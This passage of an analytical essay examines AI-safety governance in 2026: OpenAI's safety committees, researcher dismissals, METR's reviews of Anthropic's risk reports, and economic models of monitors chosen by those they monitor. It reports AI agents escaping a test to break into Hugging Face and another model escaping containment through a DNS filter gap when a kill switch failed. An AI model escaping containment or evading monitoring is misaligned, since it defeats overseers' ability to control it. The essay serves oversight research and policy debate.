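OpenAI reorganised again in the summer of 2026. It folded its safety work back into research in July, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run preparedness, moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team.

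OpenAI denies this, but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. A spokesperson for OpenAI told The Next Web that the team still existed and that the research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff inside existing teams are now responsible for biological risks and hacking, but they disagree about whether the company still has a preparedness team in any useful sense.

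For the SAG, who writes the reports it reads matters more than the dispute over the name. If the writers work in teams whose managers want to launch, a worrying result may look milder by the time it reaches the committee. The Next Web also gives the opposite argument, that people may file warnings with a central risk team and forget them, while specialists who sit next to the engineers may catch problems sooner. Both arguments are plausible, but OpenAI has not published anything that would let outsiders compare the reports from before and after the change. It is also unclear whether anyone asked the SAG for its opinion.

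### The training pauses and the release of Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the company had underestimated what the model could do.

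OpenAI describes its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where the models could execute code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the statement on 18 August. On 7 August, it had concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

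OpenAI wrote that these measures were very costly and delayed its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. An executive who cared only about speed would be unlikely to have chosen them. However, the break-in had already attracted the attention of lawmakers and the press, so a pause was also in the company's interest. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how the same executives would respond to a danger that nobody outside the company had noticed.

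It is also unclear who ordered the pause. Altman announced it, and EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports his explanation that OpenAI had committed to step in when its models' abilities outpaced its safety work. The company's own statement uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC. The SAG may have judged that Astra might be critical, recommended a halt and persuaded Altman, in which case the staff committee worked well. But Altman and Pachocki may have decided on their own and informed the committees afterwards, in which case the pause doesn't show whether the SAG can restrain an executive who disagrees with it.

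OpenAI's written rule required it to halt further development of a critical model that lacked specified safeguards. Instead, it continued some of Astra's training and testing under stricter security and kept many other tasks paused. OpenAI could argue that the evidence was only preliminary. A member of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could equally have argued that the rule already applied, but nobody outside the company knows whether any member did.

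OpenAI's August statement gives ordinary employees the power to stop some work. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity without waiting for an executive to accept a written recommendation. OpenAI does not explain in the statement who may restart the work, and the power covers individual training and testing jobs, not launches.

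The power to stop a model also depends on technical controls that work. On 20 September, another research model escaped from a restricted environment through a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up. The kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, until 1 October.

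Despite all this, OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra and published a safety report on it. David Robinson, who led the writing of the report, resigned around the beginning of October. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), quotes his view that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the deeper problem was their culture, not particular rules or laws. Robinson's judgment deserves weight because he knew the evidence behind the launch better than almost anyone, but his complaint about culture does not show whether an executive overruled the SAG.

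OpenAI did delay the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. This is the clearest public example of a delayed OpenAI model. OpenAI presents the delay as the company's decision and does not appear to have disclosed whether either committee asked for it or whether Altman had wanted to go ahead with the release.

Paul Christiano, who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the SSC on 9 September, between the two pauses. He wrote that the other members took the risks seriously, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. His presence may well have changed the committee's discussions. But outsiders cannot verify anything the SSC did about Astra, so by his standard they cannot yet give it much credit.

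### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Balesni had also worked on. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

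On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. They explained in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they chose these bodies because the bodies were responsible for overseeing safety. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor what its models are thinking, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

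OpenAI dismissed the three, citing their handling of sensitive information. The dispute is over whether they broke any rules and whether their handling of the information was the real reason.

OpenAI's research leaders gave the company's account on 9 October, and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces it in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond the matters in the letter. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They did not describe the breach, saying that the company generally keeps employment matters private.

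In posts that appear in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the researchers give a different account from OpenAI's. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and that a security guard then walked him out. He said the only reason he was given, and not in writing, was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

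Balesni had heard that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denies. According to the letter, he had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems monitorable, and discussing it with board members and senior executives. Wang's case concerned a sensitive message that she accidentally opened in an executive's inbox and reported within minutes. She had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. All three deny giving the press a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

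Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not released the investigation file, and the researchers know only what the company told them. Both accounts could be partly true. Managers may tolerate a technical breach of the rules for months, then enforce the rule once the employee becomes inconvenient. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it, so he and the company may honestly have understood the rules differently.

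No public account places any of the three on the SAG. The case still matters for the SAG's independence because SAG members work for the same company and must also guess what it will tolerate. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, a colleague who doesn't know those reasons may decide it's safer not to call METR or write a blunt memo. It is unknown how many employees have reacted this way. The letter says that former colleagues are afraid to speak, but its writers are a party to the dispute, and frightened employees are unlikely to come forward to confirm the claim.

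OpenAI's research leaders agreed with much of the letter, promised to bring in outside assessors, and called for the whole industry to keep its models monitorable. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that Wang noted the leadership's claim to agree strongly with the letter. Agreement with the recommendations did not resolve the complaint about the dismissals, since it came from the management the three were complaining about.

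Neither the SSC nor the SAG appears to have replied in public. They may have replied privately, or the SSC may have examined the file and found that the company was right. A SAG member who publicly defended the three would have taken a serious risk. The directors on the SSC do not depend on OpenAI's managers for their living, and they could have asked for the evidence, heard both sides and published a short conclusion. The committee relies on employees to tell it about dangers, so it has good reason to care whether they are afraid to speak up, even though OpenAI might have objected that a dismissal is a personnel matter outside the committee's powers.

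The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. In November OpenAI let evaluators in, but with far less access than Altman had promised in September. The researchers' fear was partly justified, although the restrictions may have had other causes.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has allowed an outside reviewer, METR, to disagree with it in public several times. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports in May, October and November 2026. These reviews are the best available test of what an outside reviewer adds to a company's own safety staff.

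The May review covered the risk that an Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's report had argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic expected to revise the report, so the criticism had some effect on the published argument, but outsiders cannot detect any effect on the models.

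The October review concerned misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm. They put much less trust in the company's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

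METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples convinced the reviewers that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The terms of this review were poor because Anthropic could redact any part of it or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, but a reviewer that knows about a veto may soften its wording before the company sees it. The review was also fairly light, since METR based it only on the report and did not inspect Anthropic's systems.

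In mid-October Anthropic agreed to better terms, under which six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions for information such as customer data and some details of how the models are built.

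METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, came from a separate project that had begun earlier. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, this time for the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR was able to tell the public this, while a staff committee that reached the same conclusion would have had to tell executives that they might have missed the crossing of their own threshold.

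Anthropic sets these thresholds, and its August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. If a reviewer points out that a company has crossed a threshold, the company can change that threshold before the next review.

METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions mattered to its findings. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, conceded that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details would have shown competitors how to speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment for the parts they can't see.

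Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot restrain Anthropic because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and the two groups are too close socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggests that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

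Gyges wrote in September, before most of these findings appeared. That METR published them weakens the charge that social ties make it too gentle, though nobody knows what a reviewer without those ties would have written. The point about authority still stands, because no review is known to have stopped a launch and Anthropic could end the arrangement if it accepted the bad publicity.

### Anthropic's trust and its public resignations

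Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a much thinner public record than METR, consisting mainly of appointments to Anthropic's board. It chose Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. The Trust was slow to use this power at first. At one point it had only three trustees and had appointed one director, when it could have chosen three of the five.

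The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director, opposed a launch or asked for an outside review against the company's wishes. McCandlish wrote that "we" began the process that led to METR's November review, which suggests that Anthropic started it without pressure from the trustees. The trustees may have had more influence in private, and may also have agreed with the executives on most things, which would be unsurprising in a company whose founders often talk about AI risk.

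It is also uncertain how far the directors would go if the trustees asked them to act. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, was confident that the same could never happen at Anthropic, partly because the directors the trust appoints still have legal duties to shareholders. Critics took this to mean that the trust's directors would behave much like any others. Some of them doubted Israel's reading of the law, since Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and its directors may weigh the public interest against profit.

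Anthropic's best-known act of restraint in 2026 came from its executives. The company had its first Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at hacking, in February, but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, estimated that the delay had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. He presented the decision as Anthropic's own. If his estimate is right, the delay shows that an executive can choose safety over revenue. It does not show what the trust would have done if he had chosen to launch sooner.

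Employees have also put pressure on Anthropic by leaving. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 and warned that the company and its rivals were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control" (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, 2026). Four days later, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman announced the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

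Coxon's resignation was probably only one of several causes, since the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed many people. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the break-in contributed to the resignation. Still, one employee's departure drew more visible attention to these risks than anything the trust or OpenAI's committees had published. Few people can use this method, and only once at the same company, because Coxon lost a job and Anthropic lost a worried employee.

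### Whether a staff committee has ever blocked a launch

There appears to be no public case of a staff committee at an AI developer blocking a launch that executives wanted. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot block a launch under its written rules, because the chief executive can reject its advice, though a strong objection might stop one in practice. The closest examples are the delays of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos models, which the companies describe as their own choice.

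The record of OpenAI's board committee, the SSC, is no clearer. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked its chair, Zico Kolter, whether it had ever halted or required changes to a release. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. His refusal isn't evidence either way, since confidentiality would apply whether or not the committee had intervened.

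The lack of public reports of a safety committee blocking a launch is stronger evidence that the committee is captured if outsiders would probably hear about a block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent committee would have a 60% chance of having blocked at least one launch by now, and a captured committee a 5% chance. If outsiders hear about such a block only 10% of the time, the chance of no public report is 94% for the independent committee and 99.5% for the captured one, so the lack of reports is almost no evidence either way. If they hear about it 80% of the time, the chances are 52% and 96%, and the lack of reports nearly doubles the odds that the committee is captured.

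Information often leaks from OpenAI. Newspapers broke the stories about the preparedness team and the three dismissals, and a formal veto of a major model would have been at least as newsworthy, so it is reasonable to suspect that outright blocks are rare. Informal influence is much less likely to leak. If the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group persuades a launch team to spend two more weeks on safeguards before the group writes its recommendation, the record will contain only the group's approval of the launch.

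## Economic models of monitors chosen by the people they monitor

Outsiders rarely see how a safety committee reaches a decision. Economists can still reason about such committees by specifying what each person wants, who knows what and who moves first, then working out what each person would do. Four models of this kind bear closely on safety boards. Economists built them to study ordinary companies, where the usual worry is a lazy or overpaid manager, but in both settings someone has to check on a person who would prefer a favourable report and can influence the checker.

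### The price of a hidden finding

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985; journal version 1986) models an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and an agent who does the work. The agent's output depends on effort and on how easy the job is, but the owner sees only the output. The owner first offers the other two contracts that tie their pay to the output and to the supervisor's report. The agent then learns how easy the job is, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof of it. An agent with an easy job wants that proof to stay hidden so the agent can do little work and blame the result on a hard job. The supervisor and the agent can agree on a side payment for the supervisor's silence. Finally, the supervisor reports and the owner pays them both.

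The owner can prevent this deal by paying the supervisor enough to report. To see how much is enough, put a safety reviewer in the supervisor's place and an executive who wants to launch a model in the agent's place. Suppose that hiding a bad test result is worth G dollars to the executive. Inside a company, a side payment is more likely to be a promotion or a good project than cash, and such favours may be worth less to the reviewer than they cost the executive. Let k, a number between 0 and 1, be the value to the reviewer of each dollar the executive gives up. The executive will give up at most G, so the reviewer can gain at most kG from silence. A reward r for reporting prevents the deal if

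r ≥ kG.

If G is $1 million and k is 0.3, the owner has to pay the reviewer $300,000 for each bad result reported. Nobody then hides bad results, but the owner is still worse off than with a reviewer who couldn't be bribed. The owner can spend less by tying less of the executive's bonus to the launch, which reduces G, or by removing the executive's control over reviewers' promotions and transfers, which reduces k.

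A reviewer can also agree not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility and a cost of supervising to Tirole's model. In the expanded model, the owner can ignore such agreements if supervising costs little and is likely to turn something up. Tests for rare or hidden dangers in AI models are often expensive and unlikely to find anything, so a committee that never asks for deeper tests may be a bigger problem than one that buries results.

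Tirole assumes that the supervisor can hide proof but can't forge it. That assumption holds for a log of a model breaking into a server, but not for an opinion that a launch needs two more months of work. An owner who paid for such opinions would get false alarms.

Tirole's model also assumes that the owner hires and pays the supervisor, which fits staff committees even less well. At OpenAI, management hires and pays the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The directors could offer members a separate reward for reporting bad news, but the published rules don't provide for one. The executive can also make the reward negative by punishing a member who reports.

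### What a report can cost an employee

An employee who thinks about reporting a danger has to weigh the chance of dismissal against the value of speaking up. Let q be the extra chance of losing the job because of the report, L the financial loss if that happens, and v the value the employee places on reporting, in dollars. An employee who weighs only these things reports if

v > qL.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher earns $400,000 a year and would need six months to find a similar job after being dismissed, losing $200,000 in pay. The researcher would also lose $1.8 million in unvested shares, which the company has promised but which employees forfeit if they leave too early. The total loss from dismissal, L, is therefore $2 million. If the report raises the chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points, its expected cost is $200,000. A researcher who would give up at most $100,000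 to put the warning on record stays silent, and would speak only if the added risk were below 5 percentage points.

Shares make up nine-tenths of this loss. A company that pays generously in unvested shares gives its staff more to lose, even if it only intends to keep them from joining a rival.

The executive doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the researcher acts on a guess about q, the added risk from reporting. Suppose a SAG member put that risk at 2% before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and at 10% afterwards. The expected cost of a report rises from $40,000 to $200,000, and the member stops reporting.

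Much of v may depend on whether the report would change anything. Suppose the researcher values stopping a bad launch at $2 million. If the executive can override the committee and a report has only a 5% chance of stopping the launch, reporting is worth $100,000, half its expected cost. If the committee can block launches and the chance is 50%, reporting is worth $1 million. Members of a committee that only gives advice may therefore be less likely to report a problem, even if their risk of dismissal is the same.

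The risk of speaking up also depends on what colleagues say. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes a 1998 model by Warther in which each director privately learns something about the chief executive. A director who passes on bad news may lose the seat, but only if most of the others disagree. Five members of a nine-person committee could each have serious doubts about a launch and still approve it, because each fears being the only one. A secret first vote would help, since members could find out how many others have doubts before anyone has to reveal their own.

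### Internal and external auditors

If people inside the company can be cheaply bribed to stay silent, the owner can bring in someone from outside. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, modelled shareholders who use auditors to check a manager. The shareholders offer a contract, the manager produces something under conditions only the manager knows, and an auditor examines the result. Because the audit is imperfect, the auditor can misreport in return for a bribe. The shareholders then reward or punish the manager based on the report.

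In the model, threatening the manager with the heaviest possible punishment can backfire on the shareholders. A manager who faces a heavier punishment will pay a larger bribe to avoid a bad report, so preventing the bribe costs the shareholders more. An auditor is worth having only if the auditor's information is good and the manager has enough to lose.

The comparison between two kinds of auditor is the most useful part for safety boards. Kofman and Lawarree assume that an internal auditor costs nothing extra but may collude, while an external auditor is expensive but never colludes. Simple arithmetic shows when it pays to use both. Let an internal reviewer look at every launch, and let an outsider re-examine a fraction a of the launches that the internal reviewer passes. Hiding a bad result is worth G to the executive and the reviewer together. If the outsider exposes them, they lose that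 gain and pay penalties worth D. Hiding the result does not pay if

a ≥ G / (G + D).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that G is $1 million, D is $4 million, one launch in ten has a serious flaw, and an outside review costs $300,000. The outsider needs to check one in five of the launches that the internal reviewer passes. Nine launches in ten pass, so outside reviews cost an average of $54,000 per launch. The owner could instead pay the internal reviewer $1 million for each flaw reported, which would cost an average of $100,000 per launch if favours keep their full value. Having the outsider review every launch would cost $300,000 per launch. Combining internal review with outside checks is therefore the cheapest option at these prices. Rewards alone become cheaper once an outside review costs more than about $556,000.

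The result depends heavily on D. If the only penalty for concealment is bad publicity costing $250,000, the outsider has to check four in five launches. The effect of a fine also depends on what it punishes. Fining an executive because a model has a flaw raises G, and so raises the price of silence, while fining the executive for hiding the flaw raises D, which makes silence harder to buy.

The executive must also have no control over a. An executive who decides when to invite the outsider can set a to zero for the launches that matter. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, which takes part of that decision away from the company. The assumption that the outsider never colludes may also be wrong. METR's critics point to its social ties with AI companies, and an outside reviewer that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid displeasing the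 executive.

### How a successful executive gets friendlier directors

*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), by Hermalin and Weisbach, models a chief executive who can influence who does the monitoring. Tirole's supervisor and Kofman and Lawarree's auditors, by contrast, keep their posts whatever the agent thinks of them. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the directors first judge the chief executive's ability from the company's performance. They can then dismiss the executive or bargain with the executive over salary and who will fill empty board seats. The new board decides whether to pay for more information about the executive's ability, and more independent directors are more likely to do so. If the information is bad, the board can dismiss the executive before the final profits come in.

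Chief executives want to keep their jobs, so they prefer directors who won't monitor them too closely. An executive who has done well and would be hard to replace has the bargaining power to get such directors. Adams and colleagues explain why directors give way on independence more readily than on pay. The directors already think their board is about as independent as it should be, so a small change makes almost no difference to them, whereas each extra dollar of salary costs the company a full dollar.

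Directors lose little from a small move away from their preferred level of independence, because the curve relating independence to their satisfaction is nearly flat around its peak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that independence is measured from 0 to 1 and the directors value a move of size d away from their preferred level as a loss of $10 million × d². A move of 0.1 then costs them the equivalent of $100,000. If the executive would accept either that move or a raise of $1 million, the directors will choose the move.

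The friendlier board may also think its own independence is about right. If so, it will also put the loss from the next move of 0.1 at $100,000. Ten such moves take the board from fully independent to fully dependent, and the boards that agreed to them count a total loss of $1 million, while the first board would have put the loss from the whole change at $10 million. This repeated version goes beyond the 1998 model, which has one round of bargaining. But *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) lists a decline in independence over a chief executive's time in office among the model's predictions, and *CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) found that pattern in data from 1920 to 2011.

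Hermalin and Weisbach also predict that a company is more likely to add independent directors after it performs badly. OpenAI added Paul Christiano to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which fits the prediction, but the attorneys general's deadline for adding such a director was also close.

Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 is a more dramatic example of bargaining power, since the staff's threat to leave made him very hard to replace. The bargaining model is less useful for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), because an executive who appoints every member does not need to bargain with them.

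Adams and colleagues offer an argument against reform. A board that looks too weak may be the best one available, since the company might otherwise have lost an exceptional chief executive, and competition should eliminate companies whose mistakes have obvious remedies. It is reasonable to ask why a company chose its structure before trying to change it. But in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, only the directors and the executive bargain, and the outcome is profit. If a launch puts outsiders at risk, neither side has to consider the harm to them when bargaining over the board's independence, and competition won't eliminate a company for harm that doesn't reduce its profits.

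### How long it takes to replace a majority

The executive's bargaining power matters less if the rules make the membership slow to change. On a hypothetical nine-member safety board that decides by majority, an executive who wants control has to fill five seats. In this example, the yearly round of appointments has just taken place, nobody leaves early, and the executive cannot remove anyone before a term ends. If members serve staggered three-year terms, three seats come up each year.

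| Terms and appointments | New executive appointees after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years to a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year terms, executive fills all nine seats | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Staggered three-year terms, executive fills all nine | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| One-year terms, outsiders fill four seats | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Staggered three-year terms, outsiders fill four seats | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

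On a nine-member board with one-year terms, four outside seats do not delay the executive in gaining a majority, because the executive can replace the other five members at the first opportunity. If terms are staggered, the four outside seats add a year to the delay, and the executive needs all five remaining seats. A fifth outside seat would permanently prevent the executive from gaining a majority, provided that the executive has no say over who appoints the outside members.

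The voting rule can matter as much as control of the fifth seat, which gives a majority on a nine-member board. If a launch needed six of the nine votes, four outsiders voting together could block it. In the SAG, by contrast, an executive may need to replace only the chair to control the outcome.

Staggered terms protect a board much less if members leave early. If the executive fills all nine seats, three terms end in the first year. If two of the other six members also resign or move to new jobs, the executive has a majority after one year instead of two. The turnover on OpenAI's first safety committee showed that this is a realistic danger. An executive could also encourage members to leave by offering them attractive posts elsewhere in the company. If the executive can dismiss members without giving a reason, the number of years falls to zero in every row of the table.

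Two or three years is also short by the standards of independent agencies. The US Federal Reserve has seven governors, and one of their 14-year terms ends every two years, so a president who relied only on expiring terms could need eight years to appoint a majority. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time, so safety board members who joined eight years earlier might know little about current models. An AI company would therefore probably want terms nearer three years than fourteen.

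### The case for a friendly board

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; final version 2007) gives the best argument against the conclusion suggested so far, that a board should be as independent as possible. A board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and it needs information the executive holds to do either well.

In one model, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about a project and decides whether to tell the directors. Informed directors give better advice, but they also monitor more intensively, because they know enough to intervene. They may take over the decision and choose a project the executive dislikes. An independent board monitors harder, so the executive has more reason to keep quiet. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board that the executive is willing to inform.

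In an invented example, an executive planning a launch has private doubts about its safeguards. The executive values good advice at 10 and control of the launch at 40. A tough board would take over the launch 50% of the time if it knew about the doubts and 10% of the time if it didn't. Telling the tough board therefore raises the chance of losing control by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of 16. That is more than the advice is worth, so the executive says nothing. A friendly board would take over 25% of the time if it knew and 5% if it didn't. Telling it raises the chance by only 20 points, an expected loss of 8, so the executive tells it. As a result, the friendly board takes over 25% of the time and the tough board only 10%.

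Filling a safety board with critics has a serious drawback, because executives may tell them less. An executive can hand over every required document and still keep back a hunch, an unwritten plan or the name of a worried engineer. This information often matters most when a launch is months away and changes are easy. A chief executive may share it informally with a trusted chair but give a hostile outsider only a finished report in the week of the launch. Axon announced its drones for schools without consulting its critical ethics board.

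Adams and colleagues describe another argument for leniency, from models by Almazan and Suarez (2003) and Laux (2008). A chief executive who expects a strong board to take away the benefits of good work has less reason to do it. Similarly, an executive who expects a safety committee to refuse a launch whatever happens has no reason to spend money on safeguards. A committee can avoid this by stating its conditions for approval in advance and keeping to them.

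Adams and Ferreira's argument supports a board that is as friendly as the shareholders choose. It does not support letting the executive choose the members, since an executive would want a board too friendly to intervene at all. Such a board would be fully informed but would never block the executive's decisions.

The argument also weakens if the board has other sources of information. If the tough board in the example learned about the doubts from test reports or staff, it would stop the launch half the time, twice as often as the friendly one. The SAG reads test results directly, so it depends less on the executive's goodwill than a board of outside directors does. The argument applies more strongly to the SSC, which relies much more on briefings from executives.

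A friendly board has an advantage only if the executive also wants advice. Executives who place no value on advice will keep quiet in front of any board that might intervene. They probably want to hear about a flaw that would embarrass the company next month, but they may be much less interested in advice about a small chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

The best kind of board also depends on how much the executive knows. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) presents a model in which a friendly board communicates better with the chief executive, while an antagonistic one tries harder to find things out for itself. In the model, shareholders do best with a somewhat friendly board if the executive is well informed, and with a somewhat antagonistic one if not. AI developers often don't know what their own models can do. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke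 into Hugging Face, and its executives could not have told a friendly committee what they didn't know. For dangers of this kind, a board that orders its own tests seems more useful than one that gets on well with the executive.

A company could try to get both advice and monitoring by having a friendly staff committee advise and a tougher board committee monitor. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Graziano and Luporini (2005) in which such a division can help, though for a different reason. But an executive who expects the staff committee to pass everything on will treat it as part of the board committee. A written right for SAG members to take disagreements to the SSC might therefore make executives less frank with them. Limiting that right to formal disagreements and serious dangers would keep most of the benefit and reduce frankness less.

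### When staff care about the mission or can leave easily

The supervisor in Tirole's model is motivated by money, whereas many people who work on AI safety took the job because they worry about AI. In the dismissal example, a researcher who values reporting at $1 million rather than $100,000 will report unless doing so raises the risk of dismissal by more than 50 percentage points. The owner then needs to pay little or nothing extra to get honest reports.

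But the owner may not know which reviewers are like this. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, studied an owner who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To prevent all bribery, the owner has to reward every auditor for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway. If most auditors are honest, tolerating some collusion can be cheaper. A company that trusts its committed staff and adds no other protection may be making this choice without realising it. The choice is much harder to defend if one missed warning could be catastrophic.

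Monitors can also keep quiet because they care about the mission. An employee who believes the world is safer if this company stays ahead of less careful rivals may see a delay as dangerous, and would then need no bribe or threat to stay silent. An executive who picks the committee can pick people who think this way. None of the four models covers this case, because in all of them the monitor keeps quiet to protect or gain something personal.

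Committed staff more clearly weaken Adams and Ferreira's argument, in which the chief executive controls what the board learns. If employees are willing to go straight to the directors, as the three dismissed researchers did in their letter to OpenAI's committees, the executive gains less by withholding information from a tough board.

Good job offers also make a researcher more willing to report. Suppose a rival would hire the researcher at once and replace three-quarters of the unvested shares. The loss from dismissal falls from $2 million to $450,000, and even the researcher who values reporting at only $100,000 will now speak up unless the added risk of dismissal is above 22%. Wagner (2007), in *Director independence as strategic behavior*, reaches a related result for directors: a chief executive can get loyalty more easily from a less competent board. One plausible reason is that able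 people have more job options elsewhere. The ablest safety researchers may therefore be the hardest to intimidate, unless all of the few companies that could hire them dislike people who make trouble.

At OpenAI in November 2023, however, the staff's good job prospects helped the executive, because Microsoft's job offer made their threat to leave believable. Employees who can leave easily may also resign when they should stay and object. Under the rules in the table, a member who resigns in protest lets the executive fill the seat before the term was due to end.

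## Experiments on who chooses and pays an inspector

The economic models assume that monitors respond to whoever chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial that tested this assumption on working inspectors in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to send the state's regulator a yearly audit. Under the ordinary system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the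 researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably making up some of their readings.

The trial covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
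- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
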